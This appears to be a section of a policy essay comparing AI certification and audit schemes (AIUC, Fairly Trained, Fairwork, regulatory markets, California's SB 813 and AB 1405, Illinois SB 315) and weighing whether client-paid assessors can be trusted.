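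AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business keeps them honest, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. Rating agencies did not have to pay when a bond they had rated highly defaulted. How strong this argument is depends on who pays the claims.

Other insurers seem to pay the claims on AIUC's policies. TBPN Digest says traditional insurers currently hold the risk on their balance sheets, though it is an unofficial summary and gets the name of AIUC's main investor wrong. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that AIUC partners with some of the largest insurance companies to provide the policies, and AIUC itself credits unnamed "leading insurers". AIUC's finances also make it unlikely that it could carry the risk alone. It had raised $15 million when Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reported its $50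 million limit. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports another $40 million in September 2026. That brings the total to about $55 million, and a single claim at the limit would use up nearly all of it.

In an example with invented figures, AIUC charges $40,000 to test and certify an agent, and the insurance premium is $100,000 a year. The agent is weak, with a one-in-ten chance of causing a $3 million claim, so the expected loss is $300,000. If AIUC kept the whole premium and paid the claims, it would expect to lose $160,000 and would refuse the certificate. If an insurer paid the claims and AIUC kept a fifth of the premium as commission, AIUC would expect to gain $60,000 by passing the agent. With that income, passing the agent would be unprofitable only if AIUC bore more than 20% of the losses.

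The insurer in this example expects to lose $220,000, so it has a strong reason to watch AIUC. It can also do so better than a SOC 2 buyer, because it can compare many certified companies and learns which of them make claims. If certified agents fail too often, it can raise its prices or end the partnership, which would hurt AIUC badly. But this weak agent has an 81% chance of producing no claim in its first two years, and until claims come in, the insurer has to judge it largely by the tests AIUC ran. Investors in the years before 2008 also had their own money at stake, and many of them still relied on credit ratings.

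AIUC could settle much of the argument by naming its insurers and publishing the share of each loss it bears. It could also let an outside body approve its auditors, as ISO certifiers do, without giving up the testing that makes its standard different.

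## The case for a public label on AI companies

Corporate buyers and insurers ask for checks on harms that could cost them money. A retailer, for example, worries that its AI customer-service agent will leak a customer's address, because the customer may sue. It has little financial reason to ask whether the developer had permission to train the model on people's writing, or what a contractor paid the people who labelled the data. Those writers and data workers are not parties to the retailer's contracts. Supporters of a public label want a mark that shoppers can see, so that companies can win customers by treating writers and data workers well.

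The fullest statement of this position is the Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024). The Forum, which carries out the work of a partnership endorsed by 54 states, argues that a private label can apply across borders and can work in countries whose governments are too weak to regulate AI or would abuse the power to do so. A label run by civil society would also stop companies from deciding for themselves what counts as good AI.

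The Forum concedes that such labels often stay small. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies only 5% of the world's forests. But the Forum credits voluntary standards with bringing ethical questions into ordinary trade and encouraging legislation. The Journalism Trust Initiative, a certificate for news organisations, has over 1,700 participating outlets, and the European Media Freedom Act now recognises it.

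### Consent for training data

Fairly Trained, a non-profit launched in January 2024, certifies that a generative AI company had permission to use its training data. Many developers train on copyrighted work without asking and argue that the law allows it, for example under the American doctrine of fair use. Fairly Trained does not certify any model whose developer relies on a fair-use defence. It believes that many consumers and companies would rather deal with developers who ask permission, but cannot tell which ones do.

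Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires a developer to own all its training data, license it from someone entitled to do so, or take it from openly licensed or public-domain sources. The developer must also check that its suppliers have the rights they claim, and keep records of the data used in each training run. The same rules apply to any outside model the company uses, whereas a SOC 2 report can leave out that model's developer. The retailer's software vendor therefore could not get the badge for its agent if it rented a language model whose developer had copied books without permission.

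A company can also get certification for a single model inside a larger product. An image generator, for instance, may combine three models with different training data. Under Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification*, the company must tell users which parts are certified and which aren't.

Fairly Trained reviews each applicant's written submission itself and repeats the review every year. It charges a company with less than $100,000 in revenue $650 in the first year, and one with more than $10 million $6,500. B Lab would charge a company with $40 million in revenue $17,300 in the first year, not including the auditor's fees.

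The low price partly reflects how little inspection there is. Fairly Trained may ask an applicant for more information, but its published process includes no visit and no independent search of the data. A developer that left a batch of copied songs out of its submission would probably be caught only through a leak or a lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit may still deter some false claims, as an audit would. The scheme's supporters include Universal Music Group and the Association of American Publishers, whose members have the money to sue and a reason to look for false claims of consent.

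Nine companies held the certificate at launch, most of them makers of AI music. Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* lists five more, including 273 Ventures, whose KL3M was the first certified large language model. Two more companies received the certificate for individual models. None of the first 14 is a large developer. The fee cannot be what keeps large developers out, but those that trained on unlicensed work would have to train new models without it to qualify.

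The Authors Guild said the Fairly Trained certificate gives AI companies an incentive to train on licensed data, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Non profit Fairly Trained certifies an AI large language model*. That may become true, but Fairly Trained first invited companies that already trained on licensed data. Its early certificate holders resemble the careful firm in the earlier example, which gained from the mark without changing anything.

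Consent also means less here than a shopper might suppose, because a licence from a record label counts, and a musician whose label licensed its whole catalogue may never have been asked. Unlike Fair Trade, the criteria set no minimum payment. The music company LANDR pays artists who opt in to its "Fair Trade AI" programme and has set up a $1 million fund for advances, according to Sound On Sound's *LANDR expand Fair Trade AI programme* (2026). But LANDR runs the programme itself, and a buyer cannot tell from the name whether an outsider has checked it.

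A label owner could require companies to have individual artists' consent if there were a way to look that consent up. The Human Consent Foundation runs a registry where people can state whether AI systems may use their work, voice or likeness, with the answers "allowed", "allowed with terms" and "prohibited". The foundation launched in May 2026 under the name RSL Media, and its co-founders include the actor Cate Blanchett. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Permissions In Entertainment* (2026) notes that developers have no legal duty to consult the registry. A label owner could make consulting it a condition of certification.

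### The workers behind the system

The retailer's AI agent might pass difficult conversations to a contact centre in another country. Fairwork, a non-profit that grew out of research at Oxford and in Berlin, certifies the company that commissions this kind of work, because that company has leverage over its suppliers, and the contact centre cannot get the certificate. The scheme covers data labelling, content moderation and AI-related customer support, so it applies to deployers as well as developers.

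Fairwork has published ratings of gig-work platforms in 41 countries since 2018. It says it turned to certification because ratings alone did not get labour standards into purchasing contracts. The standard has five principles: a living wage after work-related costs, safe conditions, clear and stable contracts, fair management with a right of appeal, and support for workers who organise.

Fairwork's assessors begin by researching the law and the cost of living where the suppliers operate. They read contracts, payroll and grievance records, interview managers, and then collect anonymous testimony from workers. These stages take 23 to 40 weeks, after which Fairwork makes its decision. It will not certify a company that obstructs contact with workers. Interviewing workers is the right method, because Fair Trade did little for the farm labourers its inspectors rarely reached.

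Fairwork also assessed Sama, the data-labelling firm that kept its B Corp certificate while former moderators sued it, and gave it a rating rather than a certificate. Fairwork concluded that a social mission does not guarantee fair work, but that outside scrutiny can lead to improvements.

The certificate has two levels, and shoppers could easily misread the lower one, "Onboard". The retailer can receive this mark for 12 months once it has accepted Fairwork's findings and signed a binding plan to correct them. If the contact centre pays $2.50 an hour where the local living wage is $3.50, the retailer can use the mark while staff still earn $2.50. The higher level, "Endorsed", requires proof that the retailer has carried out the plan. Fairwork makes holders state the level and scope wherever they use the mark, which helps shoppers who read those details.

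Companies have considerable control over what the public learns. A certificate covers one project, so the retailer could certify the contact centre and leave out the people who label its product photographs. It could also buy a confidential audit first and decide against certification if the findings were bad. Fairwork's *Certification Pathways* describes how Fairwork helps a client write its plan, trains the client's staff and suppliers, and later evaluates the results. Fairwork says it has no commercial stake in any decision, but it would still be judging work it helped design.

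In November 2026 Fairwork's website named no certified company and gave no prices. Fairwork claimed there that conditions had improved for more than 16 million workers, a figure it calls illustrative and draws from its years of research and ratings. Its method looks stronger than Fairly Trained's, but Fairly Trained has certified companies that a buyer can choose.

### The Forum's broader label

The Forum proposes a single mark, "public interest AI", for systems that the public uses directly. The mark would certify the provider, the company that adapts a model and offers it under its own name. The retailer would be the provider of its own agent.

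The proposal lists 21 minimum criteria by my count, compared with Fairly Trained's three. The retailer would need a human rights policy, protection for whistleblowers, fair pay for everyone who helps build the system, and a published environmental assessment. It would have to give public representatives some decision-making power. It would also have to disclose its data sources, which a company that rents its model cannot do unless the developer shares them. The Forum suggests that a second label for the underlying models could follow.

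An independent non-profit would own the standard and reserve half its governing seats for the Global South. Companies would first assess themselves, and an accredited outside body would then certify them. Grants would pay for the launch, after which certified companies would pay both the certifier and the non-profit. The Forum thinks that excluding industry could provoke a boycott and that including it could weaken the criteria, so it would offer companies a largely symbolic seat without a veto. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gives business one of its three equal chambers, which has sometimes made agreement difficult but has kept companies involved.

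The Forum leaves safety, cybersecurity and risk management out of its criteria because, it argues, good practice in these fields changes constantly and a label should stay narrow. It adds that if the public takes part in developing a system, decisions about safety will already reflect the public interest. I don't find these arguments convincing. A label with 21 criteria is hardly narrow, and even if public representatives decided that the retailer's agent may leak personal data in no more than one conversation in a million, somebody would still have to measure how often it does.

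The Forum acknowledges that the public knows little about AI issues and rarely calls for responsible systems. It says earlier voluntary certificates for intangible qualities such as safety struggled for the same reason. It recommends an awareness campaign and hopes governments will later favour certified systems in their own purchasing.

### Earlier attempts

Several of the seven schemes that Cihon and colleagues surveyed also relied on consumer demand. The seven schemes stood as follows in May 2021.

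| Scheme | What it would certify | State in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission white paper | AI systems, with outside assessment for high-risk uses | Proposal |
| Malta's government scheme | An AI system for a particular use | Open since summer 2020, no applicants |
| Turing Certification, Australia | Developers and their low-risk systems | Not enacted, last discussed publicly in 2019 |
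| IEEE, the engineers' association | Transparency, accountability and bias in AI systems | In development |
| Danish label | Companies' IT security and data ethics | In development |
| Elements of AI, Finland | People who complete an online course | Over 500,000 sign-ups |
| Queen's University, Canada | People who complete a two-day course | Not yet run |

Malta had a dedicated regulator and accredited auditors, but nobody applied for certification. Its rules may have been part of the reason. Most applicants would have had to build in a device that logged the system's activity and stored the log physically in Malta, a heavy requirement for a mark that few customers had heard of. The Turing Certification, which took Fair Trade as one of its models, lacked agreed criteria for trustworthy AI. The European Commission's plan became law as the EU's AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to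 carry the CE mark, although some providers may assess their own conformity.

Also in 2021, the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, was testing a mark modelled on LEED, the rating system for green buildings. Engadget reported that a questionnaire and a scan of the AI system would produce a score on five principles, including fairness and resistance to hacking. A developer needed 60 points for the basic certificate, 70 for silver and 90 for platinum. If the principles carried equal weight and had no separate minimums, a system could score nothing for resistance to hacking and still reach 80 points. B Lab later abandoned points because of a similar problem. The institute hoped its mark would become universal, but in 2024 the Certification Working Group, which it helped to host, was still working out how to design AI certificates.

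Companies can still buy broad seals. TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification* covers seven "pillars", one of which is "Safe". TrustArc describes an evaluation by its staff, a gap analysis and an annual review, but does not mention testing the system by attacking it, as AIUC does. Shoppers cannot tell from the seal what a company had to do to qualify as "safe".

Even a narrow promise can be hard to define. At least eight organisations now offer labels for work made without AI and hope for the kind of recognition Fair Trade has, according to The News International's *Global push grows for 'Human-Made' labels as AI use expand*. Anyone can download some of these labels with little scrutiny, while others involve analysts or audits. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni said that AI is now so widespread that "AI-free" is hard to define. Amna Khan, a consumer researcher at Manchester Metropolitan University,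 said that the competing definitions confuse consumers, according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal 'No AI' Logo is On* (2026). The chief executive of one of these bodies, Australia's Proudly Human, is named Alan Finkel, as is the chief scientist who proposed the Turing Certification.

### What a safety label could promise

Fairly Trained and Fairwork each certify past conduct that left records. Whether a developer had a licence for a song doesn't change while the model is in use, and a payslip shows what a moderator earned in March. But a customer who wants a safe agent needs to know how it will behave in their next conversation, and the retailer might have changed the agent's instructions since the last inspection.

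Like the two schemes, a safety label could guarantee a remedy instead of good behaviour. Companies that hold the label might promise to let any customer reach a person, to tell customers promptly about a leak, and to repay within 30 days any money a customer lost because of the agent's mistake. Inspectors could check all of this by posing as customers and making claims. Customers could check it too, since they would know whether they had been repaid.

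Such a promise would cost careless companies more. Suppose two retailers each handle 50,000 conversations a month, and a costly mistake loses a customer $40 on average. A retailer whose agent makes such a mistake in one of every 100 conversations would owe customers $20,000 a month, while one whose agent makes one in every 500 would owe $4,000. The extra $16,000 a month would discourage the careless retailer from applying or push it to improve its agent, so the label owner would not need to measure either error rate.

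But customers have to notice the mistake. If only one in ten notices and claims, the two retailers pay $2,000 and $400, and the $1,600 difference may be less than the cost of better testing. Customers whom the agent refuses because of their broken English would not know to claim. Inspectors could check for this by sending the agent the same request in different styles, but the label would then depend on a test of the agent again.

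Consumer demand for a label would also be weak. A coffee drinker chooses the coffee, but a shoe retailer's customers come for shoes and put up with whatever AI agent answers their questions. A label has better prospects where the AI is the product, such as a tutor for children or a companion chatbot. People fear harms from those products that a refund can't repair, such as bad advice to a teenager in distress.

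The promise also protects only customers. If a criminal gets the retailer's agent to write malicious code and uses that code against a hospital, the promise doesn't protect the patients, because they aren't the retailer's customers. They may also never find out which agent wrote the code.

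## The case for private certifiers designated by the state

Bystanders such as those hospital patients normally depend on the government to protect them. But few officials know how to test an AI agent, and detailed rules for building one could be out of date before they take effect. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) proposes that the government decide what result it wants and that licensed private companies compete to deliver it. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor now at Johns Hopkins University, wrote the paper with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

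### How a regulatory market works

Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators whose methods look capable of achieving it. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which. The private regulator writes the detailed rules and inspects its clients. The government watches the results and takes away the licence of any regulator that falls short.

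Hadfield and Clark expect competition between private regulators to produce better methods of regulation. Suppose a state allows AI agents to give personal data to a stranger in no more than one in 100,000 conversations. One private regulator charges a retailer $50,000 a year and sends engineers to read the retailer's code. Another charges $20,000 and gets the same results with software it wrote to check live conversations for addresses going to the wrong person. The retailer picks the second, and the first has to improve or cut its price. A government agency with no rivals has less reason to look for better methods.

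A third regulator might charge $5,000 and approve everybody. Suppose it has 50 clients, each handling 50,000 conversations a month. Together they are allowed to leak 25 addresses a month, but they leak 125. Even if customers report only one leak in ten, the state will receive about 150 reports a year, compared with about 30 if the clients leaked only what they were allowed to. The state can revoke the regulator's licence on that evidence without examining any agents. State accountancy boards, by contrast, mostly wait for complaints about a SOC 2 auditor's work.

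This check is much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose a lenient regulator has ten AI developers as clients, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, ten times the 1-in-10,000 risk that the state tolerates. Its clients would cause a catastrophe about once a century. Before the first one, its record would look perfect, and the state could judge it only by examining its methods. That would take the expertise that officials were not supposed to need under the scheme. A regulatory market therefore suits the everyday harms of deployed agents better than the disasters that most legislators now have in mind.

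The 2019 paper imagined a global market in which a private regulator could work under licences from several governments. Its worked example was an attacker fooling the AI in a commercial drone. Hadfield and Clark published an updated version, *Regulatory Markets*, in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It puts more weight on the failings of the alternatives, arguing that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical requirements, and that companies that regulate themselves do not answer to voters. The basic scheme is the same, and companies still have to buy the services of a private regulator. Critics including Keller Scholl doubt that private regulators would stay strict.

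### Fathom's voluntary version

The non-profit Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney based on a version of this idea. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman earlier oversaw Colorado's introduction of legal cannabis. Under Fathom's version, the state would designate private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs), but no company would have to hire one. The bill's early drafts relied on rewards to attract companies.

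In its statement to the legislature, quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom argues that IVOs, unlike fixed regulation, can adjust their oversight as technology and risks change. It cites three bodies of standards as successful precedents: the American accounting rules written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the cybersecurity frameworks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the LEED rating for green buildings. The first two show that expert bodies outside the legislature can write good standards. But neither body inspects companies, so they provide little evidence about whether competing inspectors would stay honest. LEED does involve certification, but a poorly insulated office rarely harms people outside it.

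The 2025 draft would have rewarded certified developers with legal protection. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) describes this protection as a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had exercised reasonable care. Someone who sues over harm from an AI system normally has to prove that the developer was careless. Under the draft, a court would have initially treated the certificate as proof of care, and the claimant would have had to overcome it, often with evidence held by the company.

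Suppose the software vendor that supplies the retailer's agent faces ten claims a year over leaked data, each worth $60,000, and loses five of them. If the presumption cut its losses to two, it would save $180,000 a year, far more than the $50,000 an audit costs. That would give the vendor a strong reason to get certified, which it might otherwise lack. But the savings would come from three customers who would have won without the presumption. If the certificate reflects real care, perhaps they should not have won. If a lax certifier issued it for $20,000, the vendor would still save $180,000, and the customers would lose for no good reason.

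### What happened to SB 813

The 2025 draft stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee, and the bill changed repeatedly before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

| Version | Who would set the criteria | What the private bodies would do | What an assessed company would gain in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The private bodies, with state approval | Certify developers | A presumption of reasonable care |
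| January 2026 | The private bodies, under plans approved by a new state commission | Certify AI models and applications, and decertify those that fall short | Apparently nothing |
| July 2026 | A seven-member state commission, at two levels | Judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum | The audit counts as evidence but does not settle the case |
| As signed | A state agency, for the assessors themselves | Assess risks and identify ways to measure them | The same as in July |

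By January 2026 the Senate analysts' description of the bill no longer included the presumption, although their cost estimate still mentioned it. Even without the presumption, the bill had opponents on several sides, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Attorneys of California. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the bill lacked clear incentives. The complaint was fair, since a company would now pay for a certificate with no set legal value.

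The July draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) sets out in full, was closest in substance to Hadfield and Clark. The commission would have written a minimum compliance standard and a higher "advanced safety standard", which required a system to achieve "demonstrable outcomes". Its members would have included representatives of workers and civil society. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not know enough to set standards for medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI. The committee's staff suggested that working groups might draft the standards. The signed law kept working groups but dropped the commission, both standards and the phrase "demonstrable outcomes".

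Accountants also influenced the drafting. The committee amended the minimum standard to cover the "design and implementation of internal controls", language close to SOC 2's. The signed law similarly defines an AI audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor could examine all of these without learning how often the retailer's agent leaks an address.

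The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 31 votes to 7 and the final version by 37 to 0. The bill became easier to support as its requirements and benefits shrank.

### What the signed law does

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating IVOs and its procedures for suspending them. Newsom has ordered the agency to move faster.

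An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. Two IVOs could therefore assess the same customer-service agent in different ways, which preserves some of the competition over methods that Hadfield and Clark wanted. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and can stay independent of the companies they assess. It must also state on its website that it is not endorsing any AI system.

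IVOs may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. An IVO therefore cannot accept a bonus for passing the retailer's agent, but it may still lose next year's contract if it fails the agent. If the contract is worth $50,000 a year and the IVO hopes to keep it for another four years, failing the agent could cost it $200,000. The agency could address this in its criteria, since the law tells it to consider whether financial relationships affect an applicant's judgment.

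The fee rule might also cause trouble for AIUC. If AIUC applied for designation while earning a commission on the insurance it arranges, the agency would have to decide whether the commission counts as a payment that depends on the result.

The agency may suspend or terminate an IVO for ignoring standards, misrepresenting facts, having conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses, keeping poor records, or acting in ways that cast doubt on its integrity or competence. None of these grounds refers to what happens after an assessment. If an IVO repeatedly missed dangers, the agency would have to argue that this showed incompetence before it could act.

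The agency might not even find out. Each IVO must file an annual report summarising its methods and any changes to its governance, its funding or the details in its application. The law doesn't require the report to name the companies the IVO assessed, or to say how many passed or what went wrong afterwards. Without these figures, the state cannot compare 150 leaks with an expected 30. A small amendment requiring them would restore the part of the regulatory market that lets officials catch a lenient assessor without being experts.

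No company has to use an IVO or undergo an AI audit to operate in California. The law doesn't mention certificates, so an IVO's client gets an assessment and decides what to tell the public about it. If the retailer has its agent audited against a standard identified under the law and a customer later sues, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court might well have considered such an audit without the law. In the example of ten claims, the audit might help the vendor win one more case and save $60,000, barely more than the audit costs.

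Dropping the presumption was the right decision for now, because nobody yet knows which assessors' approval is worth anything, and injured customers would have borne the consequences of trusting the wrong ones. But without it, SB 813 doesn't itself create demand for the IVOs' assessments, and depends on buyers, insurers or later laws to do so. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she saw the framework as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI wrote that it would prefer a federal requirement but welcomed the California laws.

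### A register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on the same day. It covers ordinary AI auditors as well as IVOs. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must display their registration number in advertising and give each client a signed statement that they followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general.

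A register would have made some difference in the Delve affair, in which a small number of accounting firms allegedly signed audit reports without checking them, because customers would have had somewhere to complain. But registered accountants and accounting firms that meet certain conditions are exempt from some of AB 1405's reporting and independence rules, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. The exemption avoids regulating accountants twice, but it also leaves those doing AI work largely under the system that already supervises SOC 2.

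The rules on auditors changing jobs became looser before enactment. The 2025 draft would have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The enacted version forbids an auditor to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client only while taking part in the audit, so the auditor can apply for one the day after finishing. It also forbids audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair independence.

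These laws came before any general duty to be audited partly because earlier attempts to impose one had failed. Legislators removed audit requirements from bills on frontier models, medical AI and companion chatbots, and Newsom vetoed another chatbot bill that had already lost its audit clause. The companion chatbot bills would have covered some deployers, because the company running the service would have been audited. Business groups had argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. A register and a designation process address that objection. In July 2026 two more chatbot bills, AB 2023 and SB 1119, still required annual audits.

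### Illinois and other legislatures

Illinois started by requiring audits. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. From 2028, the bill requires every company that develops large foundation models and has more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party for an annual audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

Each developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The report must also describe any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

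The arrangement resembles SOC 2 because the developer writes many of the procedures that the auditor checks. A developer with a modest framework may find it easier to comply than one with an ambitious framework. But the bill sets topics that the framework must cover, so a developer cannot leave out cybersecurity.

Illinois has no equivalent of California's designation process. Its bill requires developers to hire auditors, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the business groups in California had said that such standards did not yet exist for AI. California is preparing to approve assessors but does not require anyone to hire them. The retailer has no duty under either state's approach. It could read the published summary of its model developer's audit, and would learn more about the developer from that than from a SOC 2 report that carves the developer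 out.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would combine the two approaches. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke the licences of those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. The Center would receive the audit results, pass suspected violations to the attorney general and publish summaries of the overall findings. Officials would then have the information that SB 813 does not require. Obernolte also supports the Frontier Act, which would write testing requirements into federal law.

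Ohio's HB 628 also proposes IVOs, and Connecticut's SB 5 proposes a pilot programme. TechNet warned the Assembly committee that companies could face conflicting versions of "best practices" from state to state. This is a modest problem in a voluntary system, because a company can follow one state's version and ignore the others. Complying would become expensive if several states made their own audits compulsory. The EU avoids such conflicts among its members by having each government designate assessors under a common law.

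### What California's expert group recommended

Newsom also convened four advisers, including Hadfield, to suggest how California should strengthen its laws. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it calls for baseline state safety standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

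The advisers would replace SB 813's voluntary designation with a licence. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests, assess models continuously and send regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or expertise. The proposal contains most of Hadfield and Clark's original scheme, including the requirement that AI companies buy private regulators' services, which Fathom's bill left out.

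The report departs from their scheme by suggesting that California consider having officials assign evaluations, instead of letting developers hire their own auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Assignment would relieve much of that pressure. It would also remove the competition for clients that was supposed to make private regulators cheaper and more inventive, unless the state gave more work to assessors with better methods. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’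 are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent companies from running tests only for show. Both could be right, since much depends on whether the assessor or the developer decides what to test. The November report gives that decision to the assessor, who works from the state's standards.

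The report has no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His written statement, as CalMatters quotes it, does not mention licensing auditors.

The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in theft or damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. They leave out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. The report's co-authors reply that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to evaluate models for other harms. Parts of the system would carry over, such as the licensing rules, the contracts that give assessors access and the reporting to a regulator. The skills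 would carry over less well, because the Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines call for experts in fields as different as privacy, mental health and cybersecurity. An IVO with a good record of testing whether models can break into banks would still have to learn how to test whether the retailer's agent refuses refunds to people who write in broken English.

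## The case that certifiers paid by their clients give false assurance

California's advisers suggested that officials assign assessors because a developer that picks its own can pick a friendly one. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst who wrote his doctorate at RAND on the economics of AI, goes further and doubts that private assessors in any market would put safety first. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, he attacks the version of Fathom's plan for independent verification organisations (IVOs) that gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits.

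### How the drift would work

Scholl argues that an AI developer wants approval quickly and cheaply. If one IVO asks for three months of testing and another accepts three weeks, and both hold a state licence, the developer has little reason to choose the slower one. The slower IVO then has to cut its testing or lose the business. Scholl expects every IVO to end up doing the minimum the government requires and competing on speed and cost, writing that "anything else is bad business".

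An IVO that finds a problem is also in a weak position. In Hadfield and Clark's original scheme, a private regulator could penalize a client without losing it. Fathom's IVO can only refuse approval, which means giving up the fee.

In many markets, buyers counter the pressure for lenient certification. A builder may be willing to skimp on fire safety, but the person who buys the building doesn't want it to burn down. Scholl thinks some buyers of AI would see a lenient assessor as a good sign, because it suggests that the company concentrates on features. These buyers can take that view because much of the harm would fall on other people.

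The protection from lawsuits makes this worse, because people injured by a badly assessed developer would bear the losses caused by the assessor's leniency. This part of the argument no longer applies to California, where legislators dropped the legal presumption before passing SB 813.

### Rating agencies and FTX's accountants

Scholl's main parallel is the market for credit ratings before 2008. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid a rating agency to grade each package. If an analyst doubted that a package deserved AAA, the safest grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. An agency that refused to give the grade would have lost its share of a booming market immediately, while any punishment for giving it was years away. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017 to settle with the US Justice Department and groups of states,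 and both firms survived comfortably.

His second example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars. One of its accounting firms, Prager Metis, paid a fine of $745,000 over its FTX audits. (It paid roughly $1.2 million more in a separate case about its independence from other clients, which Scholl leaves out, but the total is still tiny beside the losses.)

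Delay makes a penalty much weaker, because the assessor can invest its extra income in the meantime and the partner who signed the reports may retire before the fine arrives. Suppose an assessor would earn $400,000 a year if it were strict and $1 million if it were lenient. After ten lenient years, with the extra money invested at 10% a year, it would have about $9.6 million more than if it had been strict. A fine in the tenth year would have to exceed that sum to make leniency unprofitable, or about $19 million if the chance of a fine were one in two.

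A damaged reputation can hurt a certifier quickly. Arthur Andersen, the accountants of the energy company Enron, lost their clients soon after Enron failed. Scholl replies that governments have since chosen not to destroy large accounting firms because so few remain. Andersen's case also casts doubt on reputation as a deterrent, since the fear of losing its good name did not keep the firm honest. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen had been earning millions in consulting fees from Enron.

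### Freedman's side

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, agrees with much of this criticism. He told CNBC (2026) that evaluators without government oversight could come to depend on the large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. His remedy is the licence, which would make an IVO answer to the state as well as to its client. An IVO that let standards slip could lose its whole business. Freedman also wants to separate two jobs that politicians now mix up. Elected officials would decide what risks are acceptable, and specialists would establish whether a system meets that standard. Scholl quotes him as saying this would "insulate the facts" from politics.

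Scholl answers that the facts about vaccines have not kept vaccines out of politics. He points out that the rating agencies had government certification too, and it did not restrain them.

That second reply is strong, but it depends on what the government's approval involves. American regulators recognised the agencies without requiring any level of accuracy, and a 2006 law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the substance of ratings. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, an agency whose AAA packages kept defaulting would have lost its licence, although only after the defaults began. SB 813 as signed forbids fees that depend on the result, but it is closer to the arrangement that failed because it does not tie an IVO's designation to later harm.

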